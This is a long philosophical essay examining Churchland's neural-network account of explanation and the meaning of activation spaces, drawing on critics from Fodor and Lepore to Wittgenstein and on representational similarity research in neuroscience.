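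藤原 supports the objection with an example of two aquarium visitors who see an animal swimming on its back and recognise it as a horseshoe crab. Their activation spaces for aquatic animals have the same shape, so on Churchland's later view they share a concept of the horseshoe crab. But only one visitor's space has a dimension for how animals swim, and only she can say that horseshoe crabs swim on their backs. The other visitor might try to work this out from the animals close to his horseshoe-crab prototype, such as fairy shrimps and backswimmers, which also swim upside down. But he could know how similar these animals are without ever having noticed what they have in common.

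藤原 also considers a better proposal, that the first visitor's horseshoe-crab prototype activates a second one, for swimming on the back, in a different space. He doubts that anyone can say which of a prototype's many links should count, since she may also link horseshoe crabs with food or fear. This seems less difficult for a single question, because the question determines which link is relevant. But her answer still explains little. Her companion learns from "Horseshoe crabs swim on their backs" that this animal is behaving normally. She may know no more than he does about why the species swims that way.

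### The flagpole and its shadow

When the Sun is 45° above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. The general rule is:

shadow length = height of pole ÷ tan(angle of the Sun)

When the Sun is 30° above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. The height of the pole and the angle of the Sun explain the length of the shadow. You can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with a similar case. A pendulum's length determines how long each swing takes. You can calculate either from the other, but only the calculation of the swing time explains anything.

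This was a problem for Hempel, whose model counts both calculations as explanations. It's also a problem for prototypes, because association runs both ways. As *Visual and Non-Visual Analysis in Archaeology* describes the process, a network encodes features that often occur together in such a way that activating one promotes the activation of the other. The simplest form of Hebbian learning, the teacherless kind that Churchland later adopted, makes it easy to see why:

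change in weight = learning rate × activity of one unit × activity of the other

If each weight grows by the learning rate times the product of the two units' activations, connections in both directions grow equally. Suppose that one unit responds to tall poles and another to long shadows, with a connection in each direction and both weights at zero. If both units are fully active, at 1, on eight sunny mornings, and the learning rate is 0.1, both weights rise to 0.8. A long shadow then activates the "tall pole" unit as strongly as a tall pole activates the "long shadow" unit. This is useful if you see a shadow and want to know what is casting it, but you can't tell from the weights whether the pole explains the shadow or the shadow explains the pole.

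A network that sends signals only from input to output has a direction, but the person who trains it chooses that direction. Networks can be trained to estimate shadows from poles or poles from shadows. On Churchland's later view, a prototype gets its meaning from its distances to other prototypes. This doesn't capture the direction of causation either, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A.

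A trajectory, Churchland's later way of representing a process, at least puts patterns in order, with the pattern for a spark before the pattern for burning grass. But when the Sun is at 45°, light that just clears the top of a pole reaches the ground about fifty billionths of a second later, which is too short a delay for anyone to see the pole come before its shadow. A pendulum's length doesn't come before its swing at all.

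Order in time can also mislead us about causes. When a searchlight sweeps across the clouds, its bright spot moves in a perfectly regular sequence. As the philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out, the turning lamp causes all of the spot's positions, and the earlier ones don't cause the later ones. Someone with a well-trained trajectory for the spot could predict exactly where it would go next and still be wrong about why it went there. Salmon also argued that a being who knew every law and every starting condition, and so could predict everything, would lack scientific understanding unless it could also tell causes from effects.

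The philosopher Bas van Fraassen disagreed. He thought that such a being would lack only the human interests that make causes worth picking out, and that the direction of an explanation depends on what the questioner wants to know. Some cases seem to support him. Suppose a town council chose a ten-metre pole so that its shadow would reach a bench at noon on midsummer's day. Someone who asks why the pole is ten metres tall can then get a good answer that mentions the shadow. But the council's plan, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. If a builder later raises the ground and shortens the shadow, the pole will still be ten metres tall.

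The builder's case suggests that an ordinary association leaves out the direction of causation. Changing the pole changes the shadow, but changing the shadow does not change the pole. A person who understands this will draw different conclusions from seeing a new shadow than from making one. If she comes back at the same hour and sees a shadow of fifteen metres instead of the usual ten, she should conclude that somebody has put up a taller pole. She should not conclude this if she makes the fifteen-metre shadow herself at night with a floodlight.

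So a prototype that captured the direction of explanation would need to represent the height of the pole, the angle of the light and the length of the shadow separately, and to register which changed first. In Churchland's terms, it might be a family of trajectories. In one, the pole grows and so does the shadow. In another, the shadow grows because the light sinks, while the pole stays the same. In a third, the shadow shrinks because the ground rises under it, and the pole again stays the same. A child playing with a stick and a torch could learn all of these, because her brain receives signals about her own movements as well as about what she sees.

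The flagpole therefore doesn't refute the activation account. 藤原 also allows that trajectories may capture some causal explanations, and thinks Churchland's mistake was to apply a good model of perception to too many other things. But the example does show that understanding requires more than resemblance to a familiar type, since a tall pole with a long shadow resembles the type equally well whether we explain the shadow by the pole or the pole by the shadow.

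### Lycan and Bechtel

The 1996 collection *The Churchlands and Their Critics* contains two essays on Churchland's theory of explanation, each with his reply. In "Paul Churchland's PDP Approach to Explanation", William Lycan objected that explaining involves more than activating a prototype. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for computing with networks. The paediatrician and flagpole examples both support Lycan's objection.

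Churchland has four standards for a good prototype, so he doesn't count just any activation as explanatory understanding. But the paediatrician's prototype meets them all. It is rich, the girl's symptoms fit it unambiguously, it unites facts that her parents had thought were separate, and it is the best one currently available, which is all Churchland means by "correct". The standards are sensible ways of grading prototypes, but they can't separate explaining from recognising, because none of them is about causes.

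The other essay, Bechtel's (1996) *What should a connectionist philosophy of science look like?*, is about where explanations are. ("Connectionist" means based on artificial neural networks.) According to 藤原, Bechtel proposed that scientists express their theories in representations outside the brain, above all in language, and that these theories are not activation spaces inside it. The philosopher Giere (1990) had made much the same complaint in *Implications of the Cognitive Sciences for the Philosophy of Science*, that Churchland wanted theories to be "solely in the brains of scientists", who in fact rely on diagrams, graphs, written words and equations. He compared Churchland's project to trying to study musical culture through the synapses of composers, performers and listeners, without ever mentioning a piece of music. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen later made the point about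 the life sciences, where researchers often use diagrams to show how a mechanism is organised and simulations to reason about what it will do.

A student can trace the path of blood on a diagram of the heart by putting her finger on the right atrium and following the arrows to the right ventricle, the lungs, the left atrium, the left ventricle and the rest of the body. At each step she only has to recognise one part and the next arrow. The diagram holds the rest of the circuit, so her brain may never hold all of it at once. The arrows also show which way the blood goes, which a two-way association can't do.

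This counts heavily against Churchland's idea that a scientific explanation *is* a prototype, since many explanations are too long for anyone to hold in mind. It counts less against the claim that *understanding* an explanation consists in activating patterns. The diagram of the heart explains nothing to someone who can't read it, and reading it means recognising patterns, which networks do well. 藤原 says that Bechtel's proposal is compatible with activation patterns serving as the representations inside the brain.

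Churchland moved some way towards his critics in *Plato's Camera* by including a level of learning for language and culture. According to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he also offered accounts of what language does for thinking and of how thinking can extend beyond the head, though there is plenty of room for debate about whether they succeed. Giere quotes and gladly accepts a more modest claim from the 1989 book, that a theory of knowledge must describe something a human brain could carry out. A theory in which brains read diagrams would easily meet this requirement, but so would a great many theories that have nothing to do with prototypes.

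### The squirrel that flew

The main rivals to Churchland's model describe explaining as a change in what a system believes or expects. The mental-models account, with its squirrel that turns out to be a bird, comes from *Induction* (1986), by John Holland, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Paul Thagard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the fuller set of rules behind the example:

1. If it is large, scurries and meows, it is a cat.
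2. If it is small, scurries and squeaks, it is a rat.
3. If it is small, hops and chirps, it is a squirrel.
4. If it is a squirrel or a rat, it will run away.
5. If it is a cat, it will approach.

Once rule 3 has classified the animal as a squirrel, rule 4 leads the system to expect it to run away. When it flies instead, the system drops to a lower-level rule, "if it flies, it is a bird", which overrides rule 3. In the theory, this arrangement, with more specific rules below the default ones, is a default hierarchy. The failed expectation corresponds to the question "Why did the squirrel fly?", and the system's search for another rule produces the answer, "Because it is a bird, not a squirrel." The system now has new expectations about the animal, and if these keep failing, it has to learn new rules.

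This adds a reason for looking for an explanation at a particular moment, which Churchland's model lacks. The half Moon that the student saw by day gave her such a reason. But people also want explanations of things they have always expected, such as why the sky gets dark at night. And "because it's a bird" is another diagnosis, which puts the animal in a better category without explaining how anything flies.

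The rules don't solve the flagpole problem either. At a fixed hour of the day, the rule "If the shadow is long, the pole is tall" is as reliable as its converse. The "if" and "then" give the direction in which the system draws its conclusions, which may not be the direction of causation.

Belief revision seems better placed to account for explaining, because a belief can contain the word "because". Somebody can believe that the shadow is long because the pole is tall, and reject the idea that the pole is tall because the shadow is long. Wilfrid Sellars thought of explaining as adjusting a whole picture of the world, including what we observe, what we don't and the laws that connect them, until everything fits together as well as possible. He held that no part of the picture was exempt from revision. This rightly requires more than a memorised "because". The believer understands the shadow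 only if she uses her belief to work out, for instance, what will happen when somebody saws two metres off the pole.

### Do thoughts have parts?

"The pole causes the shadow" and "the shadow causes the pole" have the same words but mean different things. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used facts like this one to argue against networks in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). They observed that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and that the ability to think one thought seems to bring with it the ability to think others. You don't meet people who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity. Their explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts that can be combined in different ways, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are combined.

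A network, they argued, doesn't have to be systematic in this way. One could represent John loving the girl but be unable to represent the girl loving John. So networks don't explain why human thought is systematic. If someone builds a network whose patterns do have combinable parts, it becomes a way of running a system of symbols, and psychologists should study the symbols. Their objection was that networks can do so many things, including things no human mind does, that calling the mind a network explains very little.

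The simplest way to combine ideas in a network, adding their patterns, illustrates the worry. Suppose the pattern for the pole is (1, 0, 0), for the shadow (0, 1, 0) and for causing (0, 0, 1). The sum is (1, 1, 1) whether the pole causes the shadow or the shadow causes the pole, so it doesn't capture the explanation.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1990) proposed a remedy, which was to combine each thing with its role before adding anything up. Represent the pole as (1, 0) and the shadow as (0, 1), and represent the roles of cause and effect as (1, 0) and (0, 1) too. To put a thing in a role, multiply each of its numbers by each of the role's numbers. This takes four units:

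- pole as cause: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- pole as effect: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- shadow as cause: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- shadow as effect: (0, 0, 0, 1)

"The pole causes the shadow" is now (1, 0, 0, 1), and "the shadow causes the pole" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Later layers can recover which thing plays which role. Each unit in this example has an obvious meaning, but the same multiplication works when the patterns for things and roles are spread across thousands of units, none of which stands for anything by itself.

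Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that they predicted this, a network that implements symbols. The cognitive scientist Chater largely agreed with them in *Contrary Views* (2000), a review of a collection of the Churchlands' essays. He said that when networks had handled problems that seem to call for sentence-like representations, they had done so by implementing such representations in new ways. Otherwise, researchers had kept to narrower tasks. He pointed out that a computer is just a network of transistors, but nobody tries to understand its software that way. He also thought there was "not even the ghost of a theory of meaning" for activation patterns, so it was premature to say what any of them represented.

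Part of this judgement is out of date. Large language models are neural networks, and their builders don't install a system of symbols and roles by hand. Yet the models can handle new sentences and answer everyday questions that require common sense, which Chater thought no existing approach could manage. This makes it harder to argue that somebody must design combinable parts into a network. But training may have produced something that works very much like those parts.

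*Phenomena and Mechanisms*, a paper on rules and representations in cognitive science, suggests that a symbolic theory may best describe what people do when they reason, while a network best describes the mechanism that does it. A mechanism can carry out a symbolic activity with parts that aren't symbols. If so, Churchland can accept that explanations have combinable parts and still claim that patterns of activation realise them. But he can't keep the suggestion that an explanation needs only a single point near the middle of a familiar region.

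### What must the pattern contain?

Suppose researchers found a virus that causes Kawasaki disease by making the immune system attack the artery walls, and the paediatrician read their paper. What would have to change before the pattern in his brain counted as an explanation of the girl's fever?

Adding the virus to the paediatrician's prototype of the disease wouldn't be enough, because the fever, the rash and the swollen hands are already in it and none of them explains the others. The pattern has to represent the virus as the cause and the inflammation as its effect. It also has to leave out whatever makes no difference, or at least mark it as irrelevant. Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. A prototype formed from typical cases will pick up many irrelevant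 features like this. If most of the paediatrician's patients with the disease had arrived in winter coats, coats would be part of his typical case.

The pattern must also fit this particular girl. If a test shows that she never had the virus, the new explanation may be false in her case, even if it is true of the disease in general.

Most importantly, the doctor should be able to tell her parents what would have happened if things had gone differently. If a drug had blocked the virus in time, she would have had no fever. If treatment had only lowered the fever, her arteries would still have been in danger. Those answers needn't be in the pattern that is active when he thinks about the virus, as long as his weights would produce them if somebody asked. A researcher with only a recording of that pattern couldn't tell him apart from a doctor with the same pattern whose weights wouldn't produce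 the answers.

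## Can people with different brains have the same understanding?

Two doctors who understand how measles causes its rash will give a parent much the same answers, even though their brains developed separately and they learned from different teachers and patients. Their brains have different numbers of neurons, and those neurons can't be matched one to one with the same connections, so no single list of activity levels could describe both brains.

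But if understanding measles just is a pattern of activation, rather than something that different patterns can realise, the two doctors must share some pattern.

### Octopuses, money and amplifiers

Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if it can depend on different kinds of physical state in different creatures. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used this possibility to argue against the theory that pain is a brain state. He pointed out that the theory requires a single physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. It requires another such state for hunger, and one for every other psychological state. If a person and an octopus can both be hungry, and hunger has a different physical basis in each, the theory is false. Putnam proposed functionalism instead, according to which pain might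 be whatever state results from injury and makes a creature try to get away.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about payments, but people pay with coins, cheques and strings of shells, and these payments have nothing physical in common. Fodor thought psychology was related to neuroscience in the same way. Fodor and Lepore (1999) give simpler examples in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*: valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, and a wooden piece and a plastic one can both be pawns.

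The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland did not see this as much of a problem. According to McCauley's *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, they replied that scientists can explain a higher-level property in lower-level terms one domain at a time. The usual example is temperature, which physics can explain even though it is the average energy of the molecules' motion in a gas and has to do with radiation in a vacuum, where there are no molecules.

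This answer seems to work for octopuses, since hunger could be one neural state in people and another in octopuses. But the two doctors are both human, and their brains still differ. If every brain is its own domain, nothing about their brains explains what the doctors have in common.

### The same map on a different grid

Churchland's own answer was that the doctors divide their activation spaces in the same way, though their weights differ. Both have a region for measles, near the one for scarlet fever and far from the one for broken wrists. In his view, which philosophers call state-space semantics, a pattern gets its meaning from its place among the other patterns.

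Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that a position means nothing until somebody says what the axes are. A village at (3, 5) on one map is the village at (3, 5) on another only if both maps use the same grid. If the axes are neurons, no two people have the same ones. If they are properties, such as the width of a nose, someone has to say when two people represent the same property, which is the old problem of when two thoughts have the same meaning that Churchland had hoped to avoid.

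By 1999, Fodor and Lepore had made the objection more precise by asking what makes one choice of axes right. In a space for faces with an axis for nose width, nearby points may well stand for faces that look alike. They won't if the axis instead represents the person's weight. Things are similar only in some respect, and the geometry of the space doesn't determine which respect matters.

Fodor and Lepore also asked where an axis gets its meaning. Suppose the concept of a dog is a location in a space with several axes, one of which is furriness. Furriness can't get its meaning from its location in a further space, because that space's axes would need meanings too, and so on forever. Churchland answered that furry things in the world cause activity along the furriness axis. Fodor and Lepore didn't object to this, but they asked why dogs couldn't then give the concept of a dog its meaning in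 the same way, without any space.

People also differ in their background beliefs. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis for nearness to Guadalajara that the second person's lacks. If this means they have different concepts of Nebraska, then almost any difference in belief makes for a difference in concepts. The student with the ball and lamp would then never have learned what her teacher understood, because the teacher knew many things about the Moon that she did not.

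Churchland could say that the two concepts are similar, and that similarity is enough. Fodor and Lepore doubted that it is. The thought of a cat is similar to the thought of a leopard, since both animals are felines. Leopards are similar to explosions, since both are dangerous. It doesn't follow that cats are similar to explosions. Similarity also doesn't explain what people do, since someone who wants a diamond may be unhappy with a zircon. The student's old theory of the Moon's phases was a misunderstanding, even though it was similar to the correct one in many ways. Both involved a ball, sunlight and a dark part with a curved edge.

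### Comparing distances instead of axes

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed a way to compare two networks' activation spaces without matching their axes. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the pattern that each input produces in each network's hidden layer. Within each network, they calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists have a perfect increasing linear relationship, and a correlation near 0 means that they have almost no linear relationship.

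Suppose that a, b and c are three colour samples, a red, an orange and a blue. Network 1 has two hidden units and produces these patterns:

- a = (0.1, 0.1)
- b = (0.1, 0.2)
- c = (0.4, 0.1)

Network 2 has three hidden units and produces these:

- a = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5)
- b = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7)
- c = (0.8, 0.5, 0.5)

Nothing about the lists suggests that the networks treat colours alike. They aren't even the same length. But here are the distances:

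| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b (red, orange) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a and c (red, blue) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| b and c (orange, blue) | √0.10 ≈ 0.32 | √0.40 ≈ 0.63 |

Every distance in network 2 is exactly twice the corresponding one in network 1, so the correlation is 1. In both networks, red is close to orange and blue is far from both. The correlation does not depend on the number of units or the overall scale, and rotating or reflecting either space would not change it. Three distances are too few to prove much, but Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, which give 196,251 pairs.

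They trained networks to sort these samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they coded the samples in four ways. Three codes were based on how much light a sample reflected at 12 wavelengths. The fourth numbered the samples from 001 to 627, which carried some information because the database listed all the reds first, then all the yellows, and so on. For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights.

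Networks that used the same code ended up with very similar spaces, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used different wavelength codes were above 0.8, which is less surprising because the codes themselves were related. Before any training, two of the codes had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Correlations between the wavelength networks and those that used sample numbers were somewhat lower.

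In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both the wavelength and numbering codes. The average correlation between the wavelength networks' hidden patterns and the inputs was only 0.232, so the networks weren't just copying their inputs. This is good evidence that the number of units need not matter.

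In the same experiment, the correlation between the wavelength networks and the numbering networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, and they may be right. But both groups had learned to sort colours into the same five categories. If sharing an understanding required sharing a geometry, these networks would have the same categories without the same understanding of them. The result also seems too weak to support Laakso and Cottrell's conclusion that their measure works however the inputs are coded.

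### Neurons and meanings

In 1998 Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's method a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that he had answered a different question. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces, in which every axis is a neuron or unit. The original objection was about semantic spaces, in which the axes are properties that a person takes things to have. Matching brain states across brains of different sizes is useful, but according to Fodor and Lepore it doesn't explain how two people with different beliefs can mean the same thing.

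They supported this with an example about rocks. One person's space has three axes, for hardness, darkness and weight. Another person's has the same three plus one for how alive a thing is, and this person thinks rocks are much more alive than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, with rocks at the same place on the three shared axes. Surely the two people don't have the same concept of a rock.

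Suppose that on the shared axes, rocks are at (0.9, 0.5, 0.8), bricks at (0.9, 0.5, 0.6) and turtles at (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). For the first person, rocks are 0.20 from bricks and 0.50 from turtles. The second person has an extra axis, on which rocks are at 0.9, bricks at 0 and turtles at 0.7. For her, rocks are 0.92 from bricks and 0.54 from turtles. The correlation between the two people's distances is about −0.98, so Laakso and Cottrell's measure would not count their concepts as similar. The example is an objection to Churchland's remarks about fitting one space inside another, but it does little to undermine the measure that inspired those remarks.

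The distinction between neural and semantic spaces is more serious. In his thesis *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) argues that Fodor and Lepore wrongly assume that each unit stands for a property, so that adding a unit must add a property. He doesn't blame them, because Churchland had sometimes written that way himself. Network 2 has one more unit than network 1, but it draws no extra distinction among the colours. Shea suggests that meanings belong to clusters of patterns, each standing for a property shared by the things that produce it. Networks with different numbers of units can have the same clusters, and Laakso and Cottrell's results are evidence that some do.

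### Different lives

Every network in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments learned from the same colour samples, but no two people learn from the same examples. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argued that Churchland therefore couldn't use the experiments to answer the problem of Nebraska and Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore call the background knowledge that varies from person to person "collateral information", and the experiments had left out that variation. According to Shea, Calvo Garzón added that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their spaces differently.

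Shea accepts this but argues that networks can still share meanings. In his view, the arrangement of points shows which clusters a network has, but isn't part of what the clusters mean. Two networks could both have a cluster for red things and put it in different places. If so, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is good evidence of shared meaning between networks that learned from the same samples, but a low score doesn't prove that their meanings differ. This view gives up Churchland's idea that a pattern's position among the others helps to determine what it means. Shea also says that his theory doesn't extend to conceptual thought, which someone presumably needs to understand the phases of the Moon.

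The problem looks more manageable for explanatory understanding than for concepts in general. It is hard to say whether the student and an astronomer share a concept of the Moon, because the astronomer knows about lunar dust and tides. The question of whether they both understand the phases is narrower. Researchers could ask both of them what a Moon that produced its own light would look like, or why Venus has phases, and compare only the patterns that these questions produce. The astronomer's knowledge of dust might hardly affect the result. But the researchers would have to know already what understanding the phases involves in order to choose the questions, because they couldn't learn it from the geometry of the patterns.

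### What are the points about?

Suppose a third network sorts sounds, and a flute, an oboe and a drum produce the same three patterns in it that red, orange and blue produce in network 1. The correlation between the two networks' distances is 1, but one network is responding to musical instruments and the other to colours.

Laakso and Cottrell avoid this by labelling each point with the input that produced it, and comparing one network's point for red only with another's point for red. These labels come from outside the geometry. Churchland also appeals to something outside it. In a 1998 passage that Shea quotes, he says that a point gets its meaning both from its position relative to other points and from its causal relations to stable features of the world.

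This brings back Fodor and Lepore's question of why the causal relations aren't enough by themselves. A reasonable answer is that causes connect the space with colours rather than sounds, while distances within the space explain why someone confuses red with orange more often than with blue. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that understanding is only a pattern, because the pattern's connection with the Moon would be part of what makes it an understanding of the Moon.

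Recent work suggests that even this may leave something out. A brain region could have an accurate map of the phases that no other region uses. Pohl (2026) distinguishes several things that neuroscientists might mean when they say that a neural response represents a feature. They might mean that the response is sensitive to the feature, that it is specific to the feature, that it stays the same when other features change, or that other parts of the brain use it. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend the idea that brains use similarities of structure to represent the world, but add that something in the system must be able to check the information, for instance by comparing it with another source.

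### From colour networks to brains

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, brought a method very like Laakso and Cottrell's into neuroscience, where it became standard. They faced the same practical problem, because nobody knows which voxel in a brain scan (a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons) corresponds to which unit in a computer model. Researchers can still make a table of how different the brain's responses to each pair of pictures are, make the same table for the model, and compare the two. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that brains and models can be compared this way because the tables leave out what individual neurons do.

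Researchers now do this routinely. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared artificial vision networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and people's own judgements of which things are similar. Researchers also compare people with one another. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) mapped where in the brain different people's responses to the same scenes have similar geometries. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only the rank order of the distances, the results for each brain region had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. Another popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gave a correlation of 0.91, although it raised the scores of some regions and lowered those of others.

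So Churchland was right that different brains can have measurably similar geometries, at least for vision, but it is less clear how much that similarity tells us. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that two systems can rely on completely different features of the input and still have highly correlated geometries. For example, suppose two students look at photographs of the Moon, from thin crescent to full. One understands the phases, and the other thinks the Earth's shadow causes them. Both brains might order the photographs by how much of the Moon is bright, so a comparison of their geometries could give a nearly perfect score even though only one student understands. To detect the difference, researchers would need cases where the two theories' predictions differ, such as a half Moon in the same sky as the Sun.

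The opposite mistake is also possible. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks which do the same thing can appear arbitrarily different on this kind of comparison because of activity unrelated to the task. In the three-colour example, we could add a third unit to network 1, with activity 0 for red, 0.9 for orange and 0 for blue, and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The network's outputs wouldn't change, since nothing downstream would receive the new unit's signal. But red would now be 0.91 from orange and only 0.30 from blue, and the correlation with the original network's distances would drop from 1 to about −0.38.

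*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a related result for deep linear networks, a simple kind that mathematicians can analyse completely. Many different settings of the weights make such a network compute the same function. Some of these settings leave the geometry free to vary, and the similarity scores then fluctuate unpredictably, whether or not the networks being compared compute the same function. The scores reliably reflect what the networks do only when a further constraint, such as keeping the weights small, forces all networks that compute the same function to have the same geometry. It is an open question whether learning constrains human brains in this way.

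Similarity between representations is also hard to measure. A neuroscientist records from a small sample of neurons, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a small sample distorts CKA, which can also indicate similarity that isn't there. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) prove that no method of estimating CKA from samples is right on average. They propose a related distance that doesn't have this defect, and test their predictions on artificial networks and on recordings from macaque visual cortex. Researchers also have more than thirty measures to choose from, and an essay in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with them. Better statistics will help researchers measure a geometry correctly, but won't tell them whether two people who share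 it understand the same thing.

### Would neuroscience replace psychology?

If what the two doctors share is hard to find in their neurons but easy to describe in psychological terms, neuroscience might seem unlikely to replace psychology. The Churchlands once thought it might. In *Neurophilosophy* (1986), Patricia Churchland suggested that "remembering stands to go the way of impetus", the medieval idea of a force that keeps a thrown stone moving until the force runs out. Physicists dropped impetus, and she expected advances in neuroscience to eliminate the psychologist's idea of memory too.

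McCauley found three predictions in her book about how psychology and neuroscience would influence each other. The first is that neuroscience will eliminate much of psychology, as Galileo and his successors eliminated the idea of impetus. The second is that neuroscience will absorb psychology, with neuroscientists explaining psychological principles and correcting them where necessary. The third, which McCauley defends under the name explanatory pluralism, is that the two sciences will keep correcting and helping each other, and neither will take over.

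McCauley bases his case against elimination on the history of science. Another theory of motion replaced impetus, and another theory of burning replaced phlogiston. In each case, the old and new theories described the world at the same level and gave incompatible accounts of the same events. Psychology and neuroscience, however, describe it at different levels. McCauley says the history of science, especially since the late nineteenth century, contains no large-scale example of a lower-level theory eliminating an established higher-level science. He expects that if beliefs and desires ever disappear from science, it will mainly be because psychologists have come up with something better.

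McCauley also quotes the philosopher William Wimsatt's view that the harder it is to translate a higher-level theory into a lower-level one, the more irreplaceable the higher-level theory becomes, because scientists have no other practical way of handling the regularities it describes. A reductionist may instead conclude that something is wrong with the psychology if its categories don't match neural ones. Wimsatt's view fits multiple realisability well. If doctors' brains realise an understanding of measles in a thousand different ways, then "she understands how measles spreads" expresses in a few words something that a thousand neural descriptions would leave out.

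McCauley's best evidence comes from NETtalk, a network that the Churchlands themselves admired. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built it in the 1980s, and it learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Psychologists had found a century earlier that people remember things for longer if they spread out their practice, while cramming works better for very short periods. To see whether NETtalk learned anything like people do, Sejnowski and Rosenberg taught it to pair twenty meaningless strings of letters with random sounds, and gave it ordinary English words between and after the practice sessions. It did better on strings it had practiced at intervals when tested after 64 intervening words, but better on crammed strings when tested after only a few.

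Sejnowski and Rosenberg took from psychology a test that they hadn't designed to suit their own network. They drew from the network a new explanation of the effect, based on how connections store information, and said it was compatible with the two that psychologists already had. They also wrote that where NETtalk departed from human performance, modellers probably needed a more detailed account of the brain's circuits. In that case, modellers would use the psychological finding to correct the neural model.

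The Churchlands were closer to this view than their reputation suggests. McCauley notes that they had relaxed their eliminativism by the 1990s, and that Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski had advised scientists to "let many flowers bloom". But the Churchlands still usually gave neuroscience priority in explaining the mind, whereas McCauley thought that each theory should earn its priority by its results, whatever its level. His position seems stronger on shared understanding, because anyone looking for the geometry that goes with understanding the phases of the Moon must first find out who understands them, and so far the only way to do that is to ask people questions.

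## Is understanding a state inside the head at all?

Researchers may still need to ask people questions to find out what they understand, even once they can read brains. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that what people go on to say and do is part of what we mean when we say they understand. If he was right, nobody will find understanding by looking for an event in a person's mind or brain.

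### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein's main example is a pupil learning to write series of numbers. The teacher guides his hand through the digits from 0 to 9, has him copy them, and points out how they recur in the tens. At some point the pupil continues by himself. Wittgenstein says nobody can state how far the pupil must get before the teacher can say he has mastered the system. A natural reply is that this doesn't matter, because writing the numbers only applies the understanding, which is itself the state that the numbers come from. Wittgenstein then asks what this state could be.

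Suppose one man writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches, and the watcher suddenly exclaims, "Now I can go on!" Several things could have happened to him at that moment. He may have been trying out formulas and found that n² + n − 1 gives the right numbers. He may have noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may just have recognised the series. Or he may have had no particular thought, felt that it was easy, and written 41.

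Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding. Someone could think of the formula without having any idea how to use it. Even if researchers found an event that happened every time someone understood, they would still need a reason to call it the understanding rather than something that accompanies it. He advises, "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all". The man is entitled to say that he can go on because of the circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used formulas like this before.

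The first five numbers don't settle which rule the man is following either. This formula fits them just as well:

n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

For each of the first five numbers, one of the brackets is zero, so the added part disappears. The sixth number is 161 instead of 41. In a simpler case, Wittgenstein's most famous imagined pupil follows the order "add 2" correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. Up to 1000, he had written what any other pupil would write, and he might have had the same thoughts.

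### Would looking into the brain settle it?

Churchland could accept all this about conscious thoughts, because he doesn't claim that people are conscious of their activation patterns. Wittgenstein anticipated this reply. He imagined a trainer who teaches people to work as reading machines, turning printed words into sounds. An untrained pupil sometimes gets a word right by accident. After enough training he gets nearly all of them right, and the trainer says he can read. Wittgenstein thought it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because the change was in how he behaved over many words. His imagined opponent objects that if we knew more about the brain, we could see when the "reading connexion" formed. Wittgenstein asks how the opponent knows there is one. If the opponent is certain before anybody has looked, he has found a convincing form of explanation but hasn't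 discovered anything.

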